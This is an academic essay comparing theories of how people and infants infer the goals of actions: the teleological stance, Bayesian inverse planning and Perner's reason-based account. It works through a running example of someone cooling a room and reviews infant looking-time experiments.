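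The Premacks also objected that if everything with a goal must be rational, no agent could ever be irrational. Gergely and Csibra answered that observers judge the rationality of actions, not of agents. When George stumbles, observers do not look for the goal of the stumble or conclude that he is irrational. They might conclude that he is irrational if most of his actions made as little sense. Gergely and Csibra also hold that observers need not approve of George's goals, because observers judge an action only as a means and do not judge the goal itself by biological or social standards.

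### Why goal inference needs an assumption

Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, explain why an observer needs to assume efficiency or something like it. Goal inference is an inverse problem because the observer must reason back from a result that many different things could have produced. Vision poses the same kind of problem, since infinitely many arrangements of objects could cast the same flat image on the retina. The visual system therefore relies on assumptions, such as that light comes from above. This assumption works well outdoors but can mislead someone looking at an object lit from below.

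In one example, a friend pours water from a bottle into a cup. She may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, measure the water, cool the cup or have a drink. The pouring itself may not favour any of these goals. Predicting an action from a goal is also an inverse problem. A friend who wants coffee could begin by planting a coffee bush, and the goal alone does not rule this out.

Csibra and Gergely think that other animals can infer goals more easily than humans because they can check an action's outcome against a short list of rewards, such as food and shelter. Humans pursue so many things, often as steps toward something else, that almost any outcome could be a goal.

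They compare three ways of narrowing down the possible goals, each with its own assumption. An observer who relies on learned associations between actions and their effects assumes that an action's goal is whatever similar actions produced before. This is quick and usually works for routine actions, but it cannot deal with new ones. It also doesn't separate goals from by-products. Running usually makes people sweat, so an observer who relies on association has no reason to think that someone running toward a bus stop wants to catch the bus rather than to sweat.

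An observer who relies on simulation asks what he would want if he were doing the same thing. He assumes the agent is like him, which is often true of other people. Simulation adapts to new circumstances better than association does, but it is less useful when the agent isn't human or is doing something the observer could not do.

An observer who takes the teleological stance assumes only that the agent is roughly efficient. Csibra and Gergely think this is usually a safe assumption because living things tend to conserve energy. The observer can apply it to unfamiliar agents and actions, but he has to know how things work. On day 4, someone who has never seen a cooler has no associations or experience of his own to draw on. He could still work out what Ada wants if he knew that the machine blows cold air, but not if he didn't know what it does.

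In their view, the three mechanisms complement each other. Association can supply a quick guess, which the observer then checks by simulation or by judging efficiency. They consider teleological reasoning essential for discovering a goal that is new to the observer. In their example, a friend pours hot coffee from one cup to another, washes the empty cup, pours the coffee back, washes the other cup, and repeats this several times. The sequence makes no sense until the observer notices that the coffee is now cool enough to drink. If the friend had used a machine that ran the coffee under cold water, the observer could also have learned what the machine was for.

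Efficiency also helps an observer tell an action's goal from its by-products, because an effect that the agent could have got more easily is less likely to be the goal. If Ada had wanted to sweat, she could have stayed in her warm room instead of running to the bus. This test does not always work, since hammering a nail may be as efficient a way to make sparks as to drive the nail in. For such cases, Csibra and Gergely suggest looking at the larger project, since someone building a wooden house needs nails in the wood and has no use for sparks.

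### Inverse planning

The principle of 1998 requires the most justifiable action, but people are only roughly efficient and observers are often unsure. Inverse planning allows for both. It is a way of computing which goal best explains an action by asking how likely an approximately efficient planner with each goal would be to take it. In 2007, Csibra and Gergely cited a model of this kind by Chris Baker, Joshua Tenenbaum and Rebecca Saxe as showing that a computer could carry out teleological reasoning. Its core is Bayes' rule:

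P(goal | action, situation) ∝ P(action | goal, situation) × P(goal)

The term on the left is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the observer has seen the action. The first term on the right is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way in this situation. The last term is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing the action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so after multiplying likelihood by prior for each candidate goal, the observer divides each product by the sum of the products.

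Suppose the observer considers that Ada may want fresh air, a goal that the table of four days left out. Everything she did on the first three days both cooled the room and let in fresh air. If he began by giving each goal a probability of 0.5, and each action was equally likely under either goal, both probabilities are still 0.5 on the morning of day 4. She then switches on the cooler, which only recirculates the air in the room. Let the probability of this be 0.6 if she wants to cool the room and 0.05 if she wants fresh air. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for cooling and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for fresh air. Dividing 0.3 by the total of 0.325 gives cooling a probability of about 0.92.

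The priors can matter a lot. If Ada often complains of stuffy rooms, he might have started with priors of 0.8 for fresh air and 0.2 for cooling. The products are then 0.04 and 0.12, and the posterior probability of cooling is only 0.75.

An observer can find the likelihoods by weighing costs against rewards. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues model this reasoning as a naive utility calculus, in which people assume that agents choose actions for their utility, the reward of the outcome minus the cost of the action. Suppose that getting what she wants has a reward of 2.5 units for Ada, and that getting up to do anything has a cost of 2. A common way to turn utilities into probabilities is to make each option's probability proportional to e^utility, where e is about 2.718. The best option is then the most likely, but worse ones remain possible.

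| What Ada could do on day 4 | Utility if she wants cooling | Probability | Utility if she wants fresh air | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on the cooler | 0.5 | 0.59 | −2 | 0.05 |
| Open the balcony door | −2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Stay in her chair | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

These probabilities are close to the ones used above. If Ada stays in her chair, the observer learns nothing about which of the two she would prefer, because staying is equally likely under either goal. The model also lets him estimate how much she wants something. If the cooler is in the cellar and fetching it costs 6 units, she is very unlikely to fetch it for a reward of 2.5. If she does, a cool room is probably worth a lot more to her than he assumed.

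Inverse planning gives a less helpful result when the choice is between a cool room and a thermometer reading of 20 °C. On all four days, anything that produces one produces the other at the same cost, so the likelihoods are equal. Call the shared likelihood *L* and the prior for a cool room *q*. The posterior is

qL / (qL + (1 − q)L) = q

The posterior equals the prior. An observer who began by assigning 0.99 to the cool room still assigns it 0.99 after four days, and would after four hundred. He may feel that he has repeatedly watched Ada pursue a cool room, but his confidence that her goal is the cool room rather than the reading comes entirely from his prior.

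With the lamp beside the thermometer, Ada would act differently depending on which goal she has. Suppose she keeps cooling a room that is already at 20 °C, which has probability 0.6 if she wants the reading and 0.05 if she wants a cool room. The probability that she wants the reading then rises from 0.01 to about 0.11, and to about 0.59 if she does the same on another such day. Two days with the lamp can thus outweigh a strong prior that no number of ordinary days would change.

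### Facts that could overturn the judgement

The 0.92 probability of cooling depended on the cooler recirculating the air in the room. Suppose the observer notices a hose that draws in air from outside. Switching on the cooler would then be a reasonable way to get fresh air, and its likelihood under that goal might rise from 0.05 to 0.5, which would lower the probability of cooling to about 0.55. If he then learns that the hose is blocked and that Ada knows this, the probability of cooling goes back up. There could always be another such fact, and he has no rule for deciding when he knows enough.

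Clarke argues in *Goal Ascription for the A-rational* that judging whether an action reaches a goal efficiently requires inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence, and that anything the observer knows might be relevant. If a man called Bob wants biscuits, an observer would expect him to reach into the biscuit tin, but not if it is locked, unless it has a large hole in the back. Inferring Bob's goal from his action is just as open-ended. If he grasps the biscuits, he may have wanted biscuits or whatever was in the tin, or his hand may have landed there by accident.

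Clarke allows that people may sometimes reason this way, but he objects to the idea that they always do, because such reasoning should be fairly slow and open to correction by other beliefs. He cites a study in which three-month-olds adjusted their posture within about a tenth of a second of an adult approaching to pick them up. By one estimate, identifying a speech sound takes longer than that. Adults can also use the speed of a person's wrist and the width of their grip to tell what that person will do with an object, apparently without knowing that they are using these cues. Clarke tried to see the difference in grip among people picking up mugs in a café and couldn't. He suggests that perceptual systems, which have access to only some of what a person knows, identify certain goals.

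Clarke presents this tentatively, and the evidence allows other readings. A baby who stiffens as an adult's arms approach may only have learned what usually comes next, which would be an association in Csibra and Gergely's sense. Even if Clarke is right, his proposal is most convincing for familiar movements such as reaching and grasping. It is hard to see how an observer could use sensitivity to grip to work out why Ada switched on the cooler instead of opening the balcony door.

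Csibra and Gergely's own answer is that observers can use shortcuts. In the later chapter, they concede that working out an agent's effort properly requires detailed knowledge of how its body moves and uses energy. Infants lack this knowledge, but they can compare path lengths, count steps, and take into account that solid objects block the way. As a result, they sometimes make mistakes, and may expect a person to act in a way that looks more efficient even though no human body can do it.

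The lecture notes *The Teleological Stance* add that the observer's skill has to match the agent's. If a carpenter takes an extra step for a reason that only carpenters know, a novice who counts steps will think the step wasteful and may look for the wrong goal. The notes treat the stance as what the vision scientist David Marr called a computational description, which specifies which goals go with which facts but not how people get from the facts to the goals. The stance could then be right about which goals people infer, even though theories of how they infer them would still have to deal with the difficulty of taking every relevant fact into account.

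Inverse planning answers part of the objection. An observer who gave cooling a probability of 0.92 before he saw the hose chose the right figure given what he knew. But Bayes' rule applies only after someone has listed the candidate goals and described the situation. Before he can calculate anything, the observer has to decide whether the hose could matter to what Ada wants, and so whether it belongs in the description.

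### Whether the account is cybernetic

In *Teleology and Mentalizing in the Explanation of Action*, Peters reports that Perner and Esken (2015) distinguished cybernetic teleology from Aristotelian teleology, which is another name for the reason-based account. On this distinction, Gergely and Csibra's theory of the teleological stance is cybernetic, because they take the notion of a goal as primitive and do not trace goals back to facts about what is good.

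Perner and colleagues place the theory in a different tradition, rationality theory. Rationality theorists hold that people understand others by assuming they are rational and working out what rationality requires in their circumstances. In this theory, it requires taking the best available means to one's goals. Perner and colleagues object that the good reasons for an action come first, and that the action is rational because it conforms to them. For example, Ada has good reason to open the window because a cool room would be pleasant and opening the window would cool it, not because of a general rule to be efficient.

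They have two objections to rationality theory. First, if Ada wrongly believes that opening the window will cool the room when it is hotter outside, a rationality theorist apparently has to say that in some sense she ought to open it, which is odd. This objection has less force against the basic teleological stance, in which the observer judges the action by the facts and not by Ada's beliefs. Second, it is unclear why anyone ought to obey the demands of rationality. Philosophers have offered reasons, but ordinary people don't know them, so those reasons can hardly be part of ordinary understanding.

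Csibra and Gergely could reply to the second objection by saying that observers only assume efficiency, just as they assume that light comes from above. An observer doesn't need to know why agents ought to be efficient if they usually are. This reply would work for prediction, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that a goal justifies an action, because the fact that agents usually do something doesn't justify it.

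Each label fits part of the theory. The cybernetic label fits its treatment of value, since an observer can judge that an action reaches an outcome efficiently without seeing anything good about the outcome. This is also true of the naive utility calculus, even though it includes rewards. If Ada kept heating her room to 41 °C, the observer could assign a high reward to that temperature because she works so hard to reach it.

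But calling Gergely and Csibra's account cybernetic obscures the role of efficiency. A control system can regulate temperature while wasting power, whereas on their account waste is evidence against a goal. An observer can also infer a goal from one efficient action, without seeing the agent correct a deviation or reach the same outcome twice. In this respect their theory belongs with rationality theory. It agrees with the cybernetic account only on whether understanding a goal includes seeing its appeal.

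Csibra and Gergely are not entirely consistent about whether observers judge goals by external standards. In 1997 they said that observers do not. Yet in 2007 they wrote that an observer searches for an end state that would be "reasonably worth the effort", and that cool coffee justified all the pouring and washing because it was a desirable outcome. "Worth the effort" could mean only that the agent wants the outcome enough to make the effort, but the coffee example is harder to read this way, because the observer doesn't yet know that his friend wants to cool the coffee. He works it out partly from seeing that cool coffee would be a good thing to have.

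The lecture notes show why the theory may need such a judgement. Someone who pours tea into a mug also moves her elbow and pushes some air aside. Her action may be as good a means to those outcomes as to filling the mug, so efficiency alone would make all of them her goals. *The Teleological Stance* therefore adds two conditions to its reconstruction of the inference. The outcome must be desirable, and the action must not serve another comparably desirable outcome equally well. The notes suggest treating desirability as objective, so that the observer can judge it without knowing what the agent has in mind. This rules out displacing air as her goal, but not filling the mug. But an observer who judges desirability is already asking what is good about the outcome, which on the reason-based account is part of understanding any goal.

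## Goals as outcomes worth bringing about

On the reason-based account, an observer who understands Ada's goal can see what is good about a cool room and why that gives Ada a reason to open the window. Perner and Roessler set out the account in a 2010 chapter and later developed it with Frank Esken, Beate Priewasser and others. They hold that people make sense of others' actions with the same practical reasoning they use to decide what to do themselves.

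### From a good outcome to a reason for acting

Perner and colleagues give the example of someone who goes to a cafeteria to eat. Having food would be good for her, and going to the cafeteria is an effective way to get it, so she has a good reason to go. They list five features of this explanation.

This explanation of her trip is teleological because it cites the state she will bring about, in which she has something to eat. The cybernetic account and the teleological stance share this feature, but not the next one, which concerns value. Perner and colleagues follow Aristotle, for whom a goal is "the good to be achieved". They use "good" in a minimal sense that includes outcomes that are merely attractive or useful. Roessler and Perner also count things that are fun, or that someone has to do as part of a job.

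The same outcome can be good for one individual and bad for another. Getting wet is unpleasant for Max, but it would be pleasant for Millie if she were a frog. Roessler and Perner point out that this difference is not a disagreement, because "good for Max" is a fact about Max, whereas "good according to Max" is about his opinion. An observer can therefore allow for different needs and tastes without thinking about different points of view.

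The value of the outcome and the means of reaching it together form a normative reason, a fact or set of facts that counts in favour of doing something. Both are needed. Ada has no reason to open the window to cool the room if it's hotter outside, because opening it wouldn't work, or if she is already cold, because a cooler room wouldn't be pleasant. Perner and colleagues follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in holding that intentional actions are the ones for which it makes sense to ask for such reasons. It makes sense to ask for Ada's reason for opening the window, but not for a reason why her pupils widened, because that has only a cause.

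This suggests a different explanation of why equifinality is a clue to goals. On each of the four days, Ada's reason combines a fact about value with a fact about means. The fact about means changes when the latch sticks or the weather turns, and her action changes with it. But her reason always includes the fact that a cool room would be pleasant. An observer can therefore find the goal by looking for what the four reasons have in common.

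Perner and colleagues also hold that reasons are facts, not mental states. If the cafeteria is closed, the hungry person was wrong to think she had a good reason to go there. They therefore disagree with the "theory theory", which says that people understand one another through a theory about mental states. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff summarised that theory as the principle that someone who wants an event and believes an action will cause it will do that action. Perner and colleagues object that this describes a regularity, like those that describe inanimate objects, and leaves out whether the action makes sense. On their account, the observer asks whether food would be desirable and whether the person knows how to get it. The observer can still take feelings into account, because relief from hunger is part of what makes eating good.

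Pierre Jacob objects, in *If teleology is the answer, what was the question?*, that a fact can justify an action but can't cause it unless the agent represents it in her mind. The heat of the room can't move Ada to open the window unless she registers it. Perner and Roessler had suggested in 2010 that it is enough for the action to depend on the fact, meaning that she would not have opened the window if the room had been cool. Jacob replies that mathematical facts also depend on one another in this way without causing one another. He seems right that the heat alone doesn't fully explain what moved Ada. But an observer could still use the heat to work out her goal without a complete causal explanation. Roessler and Perner also accept that a fact can become an agent's own reason only if she is aware of it.

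Finally, reasons are public. If it would be good for someone to eat, other people have a potential reason to fetch her food, or at least not to get in her way. Roessler and Perner attribute this to people valuing one another. Someone who values Max will tend to move from "staying dry is good for Max" to "it would be good if Max stayed dry", and can then see a reason to lend him an umbrella.

According to simulation theory, by contrast, an observer must imagine being hungry himself to work out what another person's hunger gives her reason to do. Perner and colleagues doubt that people routinely do this without noticing. Someone who imagines a sinister follower while walking through a dark park may feel afraid and speed up, but he knows that his imagination caused the fear.

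### The baker who gets up at three

Peters quotes an example from Perner and Esken (2015) in which Bernhard the baker gets up at 3 a.m. because he has to have the bread ready by 7 and can't do that if he gets up later. Perner and Esken noticed that they had explained his unusual hours by giving reasons, without mentioning his beliefs or desires. They took this as a sign that people normally explain actions this way and think about mental states only in special cases.

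A desire alone would explain much less. If someone asked why Bernhard gets up at 3 and was told that he wants to, she would probably ask why he wants to. Scientia's *Child's Play* (2017), an article about Perner and Priewasser's research, makes this point about odd behaviour in general. Roessler and Perner add that when we say what people want, we are often just saying what goals they are pursuing, so "Max wants to stay dry" may only repeat that staying dry is his goal.

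Knowing Bernhard's reason also helps predict what he will do. If his customers agreed to wait until 8, he could stay in bed until 4. Someone who knew only his habit would still expect him to get up at 3.

Peters thinks that explanations like the baker's are shorthand for explanations in terms of mental states. In his example, a woman runs towards a train because that is the way to catch it. If someone adds "but she doesn't believe it", it becomes hard to see why she would run. Peters concludes that people who give the short explanation have already implicitly inferred what she believes.

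The example shows that people will withdraw the explanation if they learn that she lacks the belief, but they may not have been thinking about her beliefs when they gave it. Someone who says that a match lit because Ada struck it would also withdraw that explanation on learning that the room had no oxygen, even if he had not been thinking about oxygen. Peters also draws on studies in social psychology to support his wider claim that adults mainly explain actions by mental states. If he is right, adults could still use the reason-based account for ordinary cases, but it would not be their main way of understanding people.

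### From what people should do to what they will do

People have some reason to do far more than they do. Ada has reason to cool her room, ring her mother, learn first aid and clean behind the fridge. An observer who expected her to do all of these would usually be wrong.

Perner and Esken call the constraints an observer needs "competency", because the word covers both being able to do something and being the person responsible for doing it. In an example from Perner and colleagues, a woman who has just had a knee operation is hungry. She has a reason to get food from the cafeteria, but she can't walk there, so no one should predict that she will. Her hunger and her bad knee together give a friend a reason to go instead. Responsibility also narrows the predictions. If the flat above Ada's is too hot and its tenant is at home, an observer would expect the tenant, not Ada, to open its windows.

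Competency also includes access to information, because a person can act on a fact only if it has reached her. If a friend leaves a cooler in Ada's hall while her back is turned, the observer shouldn't expect her to use it yet. He can work this out without considering her beliefs, from the fact that the cooler arrived outside her field of vision. Pointing to the cooler would bring it into view and enable her to use it, so he could then change his prediction.

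Roessler and Perner think that young children may learn about reasons through exchanges such as showing someone a nice book and finding that the person looks at it. The child can make sense of this in terms of how nice the book is and where the person is attending, with only a minimal grasp of what goes on in the person's mind.

Jacob objects that reasons seem best suited to explaining an action that has already happened, but psychologists often test children by asking what someone will do next. He argues that Perner and Roessler must therefore hold that, for young children, predicting an action and explaining it are symmetrical. Competency makes this symmetry more plausible. If Ada has a good reason to do something, can do it, knows the relevant facts and is the right person to do it, the facts that would explain her action afterwards are also grounds for expecting it.

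The resulting predictions are still quite imprecise. Suppose Ada has time either to cool the room or to ring her mother before a meeting. She is competent to do both, so the observer can't tell from her competence alone which she is more likely to do. With inverse planning, he could give each option a probability based on its reward and cost. Perner and colleagues could perhaps borrow this method by measuring the strength of reasons, but they propose no such measure.

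### Finding a goal among the remaining outcomes

After four days, the record fits three possible goals equally well: a cool room, a thermometer reading of 20 °C, and Ada's comfort. An observer who follows the reason-based account asks what reason there would be to bring about each. A cool room is pleasant in hot weather, but a thermometer reading does nobody any good by itself, so he takes the cool room to be the goal and the reading to be a by-product. He would reconsider if he learned that Ada was testing the thermometer for a manufacturer.

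As a candidate for Ada's goal, comfort competes less with the cool room than the reading does. A cool room is good in large part because Ada would be comfortable in it, so an observer who asks why she wants the room cool will arrive at her comfort. He can stop there, because comfort needs no further reason. He can tell in the same way that opening the window was a means, since he has to mention the cool air to explain what was good about opening it.

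An observer who looks for a good outcome still has to watch how Ada's actions vary. Fresh air is good too, so on day 1 the observer couldn't rule it out as Ada's goal by considering its value. The evidence against it came on day 4, when Ada switched on a cooler that only recirculates the air.

Some good outcomes may also accompany the goal every time. Suppose Ada has chocolate in her cupboard, and cooling the room keeps it from melting. Saving the chocolate is worthwhile, but she may have forgotten that it's there. An observer who considered only the facts about value might conclude that she was trying to save it. He could avoid the mistake if he knew that she had forgotten, or he could move the chocolate to the fridge and see whether she still cools the room.

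### Whether reasons or rationality come first

For Csibra and Gergely too, a goal is a reason that justifies an action, but the observer first checks whether the action is a rational means to some outcome. If it is, that outcome counts as the reason.

Origins of Mind, a set of lecture slides by Butterfill, presents this inference as planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and looks for a best available means to it. An observer sees the means and infers the goal, and neither of them has to ask what is good about the outcome.

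Perner and colleagues reverse the order. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an account of rationality is an account of the capacity to perceive reasons and conform to them.

The two accounts disagree if Ada heats her room to 41 °C by the quickest and cheapest method available. On the efficiency account, that temperature justifies what she does because she has chosen the best way to reach it. On the reason-based account, even a good method has nothing in its favour if the outcome is worthless. An observer would have to find something good about the heat, such as that it dries out damp timber, to see any reason for her to turn up the heating.

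The order also matters for the imaginary days when the weather stayed the same and Ada cooled her room with the window, then ice, then wet sheets, then a cooler. A strict principle of efficiency could explain only why she opened the window. On the reason-based account, she had some reason for all four actions, because each is an effective way to get something good, but she had a better reason to open the window. This is closer to what most people would say about her.

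But Perner and colleagues still need some way to treat wasted effort as evidence about an agent's goal. If Ada walks past a working window to fetch a cooler from the cellar, an observer ought to wonder whether she has another goal. He can infer this by comparing her reasons, since it's puzzling that she acted on a weaker reason when she had a stronger reason to do something else. Perner and colleagues leave room for such comparisons when they say that going to the cafeteria may be the best way to get food in the circumstances. In practice, making these comparisons will require an observer to judge efficiency much as Csibra and Gergely describe.

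### Value as a prior

Someone who holds a cybernetic or efficiency account could accept that observers pay attention to value, but argue that value only indicates which goals are likely. People want cool rooms far more often than they want thermometer readings, so before Ada does anything, an observer should think a cool room is the more probable goal. In inverse planning, this is a high prior probability. In the test for the controlled variable, it could be a reason to disturb the temperature first.

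This reply seems to succeed as an account of how observers find the goal. Whenever an observer prefers the better of two candidate goals, a theorist can say that the observer gave it a higher prior. Finding an outcome that is good but rarely pursued wouldn't rule this out, because the theorist can let the prior depend on how good the outcome seems as well as on how often people pursue it. So we can't tell from the observer's guesses about Ada's goal whether he treats value as a prior or as a reason.

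The observer's behaviour once he knows Ada's goal is more informative. Suppose Ada keeps cooling a room that is already at 20 °C whenever a lamp warms the thermometer. With the probabilities used earlier, four such days would raise the probability that her goal is the thermometer reading from a prior of 0.01 to about 0.995. If value mattered only in setting the prior, the observer would then have nothing more to find out about her goal.

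On the reason-based account, an observer can predict that Ada will stop when the number falls to 20 and still not understand what she is doing. He would try to find out what the reading is for. If he found nothing good about it, Perner and colleagues think he could either work out how the action makes sense from Ada's point of view or give up explaining it as an intentional action.

An observer who understands Ada's goal by seeing that a cool room would be good for her should also be readier to help. Suppose the cooler's plug falls out while she is across the room with her hands full. He already has a reason to push it back in. If he had only assigned a probability of 0.99 to her wanting a cool room, he could predict that she would probably come over and do it herself, but he would have no such reason to help.

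| What the observer knows | If value is only a prior | If value is a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Several goals fit Ada's actions | He favours the better outcome | He favours the better outcome |
| She wants a cool room | He predicts what she will do | He predicts what she will do and sees a reason to help |
| She wants a reading of 20 °C | He predicts what she will do | He predicts what she will do, but asks what the reading is for and sees less reason to help |

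Roessler and Perner think this link with helping is a strength of their account. They contrast their account with a value-free theory of mind, which an observer could use equally well to help people or to exploit them. They suggest that such a theory would be more useful to a cold-minded manipulator, since reasons to cooperate would not distract him, and that psychopaths might prefer it.

Reason-based accounts also distinguish helping someone from helping something to work. A surgeon who implants a pacemaker helps a heart to pump blood, but the person she helps is the patient. Similarly, someone who frees a jammed vent next door helps the residents, not the cooling system. An observer who saw Ada's movements only as having a function, like the beating of a heart, could keep them going without seeing this as a way of helping her.

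A theorist who treats value as a prior could explain the helping by adding a separate motive. The observer works out what Ada wants, then helps because he likes good things to happen to people. This would produce the helping behaviour in the right-hand column of the table. But if understanding goals and wanting to help are separate, one could develop well before the other. Roessler and Perner hold that they depend on each other, so the two should appear at about the same time.

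A single failure to help would be only weak evidence against Perner and colleagues' view, because they allow that an observer may be distracted or have something more pressing to do. Adults are also hard to test, since they may help a friend with a seemingly pointless project just because it matters to her. Young children should provide clearer evidence if, as Perner and colleagues believe, they can make sense of an action only when they can see something good about its goal.

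### When children might begin to see reasons

Perner, Tobias Schlicht and colleagues propose that children come to understand actions in stages. The ages given here are from the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), which supported their project from 2018 to 2022. At 6 to 12 months, infants understand goal-directed actions as regularities and are not sensitive to reasons, so they should expect an agent to do what it usually does. At about 18 months, they begin to judge whether goals are desirable, and should expect an agent to do what it ought to do to bring about a desirable goal. At about 4 years, they understand that a person can act on reasons as that person sees them, and should expect someone with a false belief to act on it.

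Ada's fourth day shows how these expectations differ, assuming the children know enough about weather and coolers. A child at the earliest stage would expect her to open something to let in air, as she usually does in hot weather. A child at the next stage would expect her to switch on the cooler, because letting in hotter air would make the room hotter. If Ada wrongly thought it was cooler outside, only a child at the last stage would expect her to open the window.

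The researchers chose 18 months because infants begin to help spontaneously at around that age. If seeing that a goal is desirable also gives a child a reason to help with it, the two abilities should emerge together. A theory of mind that leaves out value gives no reason to expect a change at this age. *Teleology first* (Schlicht, Brandl and colleagues, 2021), a related commentary, argues that children understand goals before they understand knowledge or belief.

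To test the change at 18 months, the researchers showed infants two balls that ended up in different places. One seemed to act intentionally and the other rolled mechanically. Infants who connect goals with value should be more interested in where the intentional ball went, because it ought to have had an interesting reason for going there. The researchers found this version of the test unsatisfactory. A working version could distinguish the reason-based account from theories that ignore value, but it could not rule out value as a prior. If agents usually pursue good things, the place an agent chooses is more likely to contain something good.

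The proposal also conflicts with Csibra and Gergely's view that infants understand actions teleologically from about nine months. If infants expected an agent to do what it usually does, they should expect a ball that has always jumped to keep jumping after the barrier is removed. Yet infants in Gergely and Csibra's experiment looked longer when the ball kept jumping. Perner and Schlicht could answer that the infants were relying on a broader regularity, for example that self-moving things usually go straight when nothing is in the way. The infants would have had to learn this from other agents, because they had only seen the ball jump.

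## What infants infer from varied actions with one outcome

Infants are useful for testing the three accounts because they know much less than adults about what agents usually want. A 9-month-old who watches a red block reach a striped cylinder by several routes has no past experience with blocks, so she has to rely on what she sees.

If equifinality by itself marks a goal, an infant should take the cylinder to be the block's goal once she has seen the block reach it by different routes. On Gergely and Csibra's account, each route must also be efficient. The cybernetic account doesn't require efficiency, but the variation must correct for a disturbance. A block meets this condition if it swerves further when a wall is wider, but not if it swerves across an empty floor, where the infant can see nothing to correct for. Perner, Schlicht and colleagues hold that infants under 12 months understand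 actions only as regularities, so an infant that young should expect the block to keep doing what it has been doing.

### Two ways to measure what an infant expects

Most of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things. Researchers show an infant the same event repeatedly until she loses interest, which psychologists call habituation. Király, Jovanovic and colleagues (2003), in *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy*, counted an infant as habituated once her last three looks averaged less than half as long as her first three. Once an infant has habituated, researchers change the scene and show her two different events in turn. If she looks longer at one, they infer that it did not fit what she expected. This evidence is indirect, since infants also look longer at things that are simply new.

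In 1998 Amanda Woodward used this method to test whether infants take the goal of a reach to be an object or a place. Infants of 6 and 9 months watched a hand repeatedly grasp one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys, so the hand could reach either for the same toy in a new place or for the other toy in the old place. The infants looked longer when it grasped the other toy, which suggests that they had taken the first toy to be the goal. Király and colleagues mention that the infants may instead have merely learned to associate the look of the hand with the look of the toy.

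The second method measures predictions. An eye tracker records where the infant looks before the agent reaches a target, for example while a hand pauses halfway to two toys that have just swapped places. Researchers treat the infant's first look at one of the toys, called an anticipatory gaze, as a guess about where the hand will go. This is harder for the infant than a looking-time test because she has to work out what will happen before it does.

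### The ball and the barrier

The jumping ball that Gergely and Csibra cited against the Premacks comes from an experiment with 12-month-olds by Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. *Teleological Stance* (Wik, 2021), a student thesis that reviews this research, describes the display. A large ball and a small ball swell and shrink in turn. The small one goes up to a barrier, retreats, then jumps over it and touches the large one. A control group saw the same jump with the barrier behind the small ball, where it did not block the way.

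With the barrier gone, only the first group looked longer at the needless jump than at a straight path, even though the straight path was new to them. The efficiency account predicts this pattern. An infant who expected only that the small ball would reach the large one would have no reason to find the jump odd, since the jump gets it there too.

The swelling and shrinking might have led the infants to see the balls as alive. In 1999 Csibra and colleagues tested 9- and 12-month-olds with a ball that flew over the barrier as if someone might have thrown it, and got the same result. The control group saw a barrier with room to pass underneath, so flying over it was unnecessary. In another study, which Wik credits to Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 12-month-olds attributed a goal even to a ball that a third ball had knocked into motion. A ball that only coasts after a knock can't correct its course,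 so the infants probably relied on how well its path fitted the barrier rather than on an idea of feedback control.

At first, infants may need to see an agent reach a goal in order to infer it. In a 2009 study by Amanda Brandone and Henry Wellman, a person reached over a barrier for a ball and either grasped it or fell short. Once the barrier was gone, 10- and 12-month-olds looked longer at an unnecessarily indirect reach in both cases, but 8-month-olds did so only if the person had grasped the ball. By 10 months, then, infants seem able to use an action's direction and efficiency to infer a goal they have never seen the agent reach.

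In 2017, Shari Liu and Elizabeth Spelke ran a finer test of whether infants expect agents to act efficiently. Six-month-olds first watched an agent make high jumps over nothing. A low barrier then appeared, and the agent cleared it with either the familiar high jump or a new low one. The infants looked longer at the high jump, which took more effort than necessary. Both jumps got the agent past the barrier to the same place, so neither the outcome nor the avoidance of the barrier can explain the difference in looking time.

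### The same detours with and without a reason for them

None of these experiments tested whether varied routes would be enough if they were inefficient. A study of 9-month-olds comes closest to testing this, although it was mainly meant to settle a dispute about preferences. Other researchers had found that infants who saw an agent approach the only object in view did not expect the agent to keep approaching that object when a second one appeared. Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon suggested that infants can't predict what the agent will do until they know which object it prefers.

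Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, suspected that the infants had never attributed a goal. They showed three groups of 16 infants a red block that made four detours of varying width to a single object. All three groups saw the same paths. In the first group, a wall stood in the way, and each detour was as wide as the wall required. The second group saw no wall, and the third saw a wall that was always too short to justify the detours. The first object then moved to the other side, a second object appeared in its place, and the block went to one of them.

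| Setting of the detours | Looking time when the block went to the new object | Looking time when it went to the old object | Infants who looked longer at the new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wall that required them | 10.8 seconds | 7.4 seconds | 12 of 16 |
| No wall | 5.1 seconds | 6.0 seconds | 7 of 16 |
| A wall too short to require them | 7.6 seconds | 9.7 seconds | 8 of 16 |

Only the first group looked reliably longer when the block abandoned its old object. These infants knew no more than the others about whether the block would prefer the new object, so they did not need that information to expect the block to keep its goal.

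The design also bears on equifinality, although Hernik and Southgate don't present it that way. Infants in all three groups saw the block approach the same object four times, by different routes. Not all the groups attributed the goal, so neither the varied routes nor the persistence was enough for 9-month-olds to attribute it.

Whether efficiency made the difference is less clear. In the first group the detours were efficient, but they also grew and shrank with the wall, as they would if the block were correcting for a disturbance. In the other two groups they varied for no visible reason. The result therefore counts against the idea that variation alone is enough, but it fits both the efficiency account and a strict version of the cybernetic account. Showing infants a block that always goes around the wall with a large margin could separate these two accounts. Its detours would still adjust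 to the wall's width, so infants should attribute a goal to it on the cybernetic account, but not on the efficiency account, provided the margin looked wasteful to them.

The groups were also small. The difference between the first and third groups was only just significant (p = 0.048), so a difference at least this large would turn up nearly one time in twenty if the wall had no effect.

### Unfamiliar agents that always do the same thing

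Efficient movement may not be enough for infants to attribute a goal either, at least when they are younger and watching something unfamiliar. In 2005 Kazunori Kamewari and colleagues showed 6.5-month-olds an agent that went round an obstacle to reach its goal. The infants treated the detour as goal-directed when the agent was a person or a humanoid robot, but not when it was a moving box. Csibra (2008), in *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, repeated the test with a box that sometimes went round the left side and sometimes the right. According to Wik, infants of the same age now attributed a goal to the box.

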